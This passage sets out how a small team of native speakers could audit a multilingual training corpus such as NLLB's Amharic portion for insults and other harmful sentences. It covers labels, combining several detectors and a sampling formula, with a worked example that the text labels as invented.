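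Audit notes describe what is in a corpus without changing it. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest a quality score for each language and a list of known problems, as an alternative to filtering. Birhane and colleagues go further and recommend publishing the raw scores from several detectors, so that each user can choose a threshold. Publishing the scores suits a corpus with uses as different as court translation and children's reading apps. The drawback is that the abuse stays public. Sentences that insult a named woman or reveal her address should be deleted whatever the corpus is for.

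Few developers document their filters in useful detail. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent reports on language models often describe their filters in a sentence or two, and that most developers don't release the code.

### An audit that a small team could carry out

Three speakers of a language, at least two of them women, could audit even a corpus as large as the Amharic part of NLLB in about a week. They should begin by reading 100 random lines to catch obvious problems, such as text in the wrong language. Kreutzer and colleagues found that this took from under two minutes, for a native speaker reading clean English, to two hours, for someone who did not know the language. People who did not know the language still correctly judged whether a line was usable for 79% of CCAligned lines, so outsiders can help at this stage, although they can't be expected to recognise insults.

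Next, the team should agree on its labels. At a minimum, it needs separate labels for insults, sexual advertising, polite stereotypes, and abuse quoted in order to report it. Only the first three would count as harmful.

The team should then run several detectors, because each misses different things, and keep every sentence that any of them flags on the list of flagged sentences. A reasonable mixture would be a word list that speakers wrote, including the usual prefixes and endings, a multilingual classifier, and an English detector run on the translated side of each pair. A large language model could check some of the flagged sentences, provided the team first tests the model against the team's own labels.

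Two speakers should read a random sample of the flagged sentences and a larger one of the rest, with the third settling disagreements. The estimate of the harmful total is:

harmful sentences = F × (share of flagged sample that is harmful) + U × (share of unflagged sample that is harmful)

F is the number of flagged sentences in the corpus, and U is the number of unflagged ones. The table gives an invented result for 16.14 million sentences, with 95% ranges calculated by the method Birhane and colleagues used.

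| | In corpus | Read | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 484,200 | 500 | 60 | 58,000 | 46,000–73,000 |
| Not flagged | 15,655,800 | 3,000 | 3 | 16,000 | 5,000–46,000 |

The team would report about 74,000 harmful sentences, a rate of 0.46%. Adding the lower ends of the two ranges, and then the upper ends, gives a cautious range of 51,000 to 119,000, or 0.3% to 0.7%. Reading 3,500 sentences takes each speaker about ten hours. Any extra time should go to unflagged sentences, because they cause most of the uncertainty.

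The same readers should label a few hundred sentences about women separately, because the rate in those sentences could be much higher than the overall rate. The team should also report what share of names are women's.

Some findings, like those for which Nigatu and colleagues withheld names, could harm the speakers of a language. A team could leave such details out of its public notes and send them to the corpus's maintainers, who need them to fix the problem.

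If the team then decides to filter, it should read 200 of the sentences due for deletion and measure women's share of names before and after filtering. In the invented example, 440 of the 500 flagged sentences in the sample were harmless. The speakers should therefore first find which detector or listed word caused most of the false alarms, correct it and draw a new sample.
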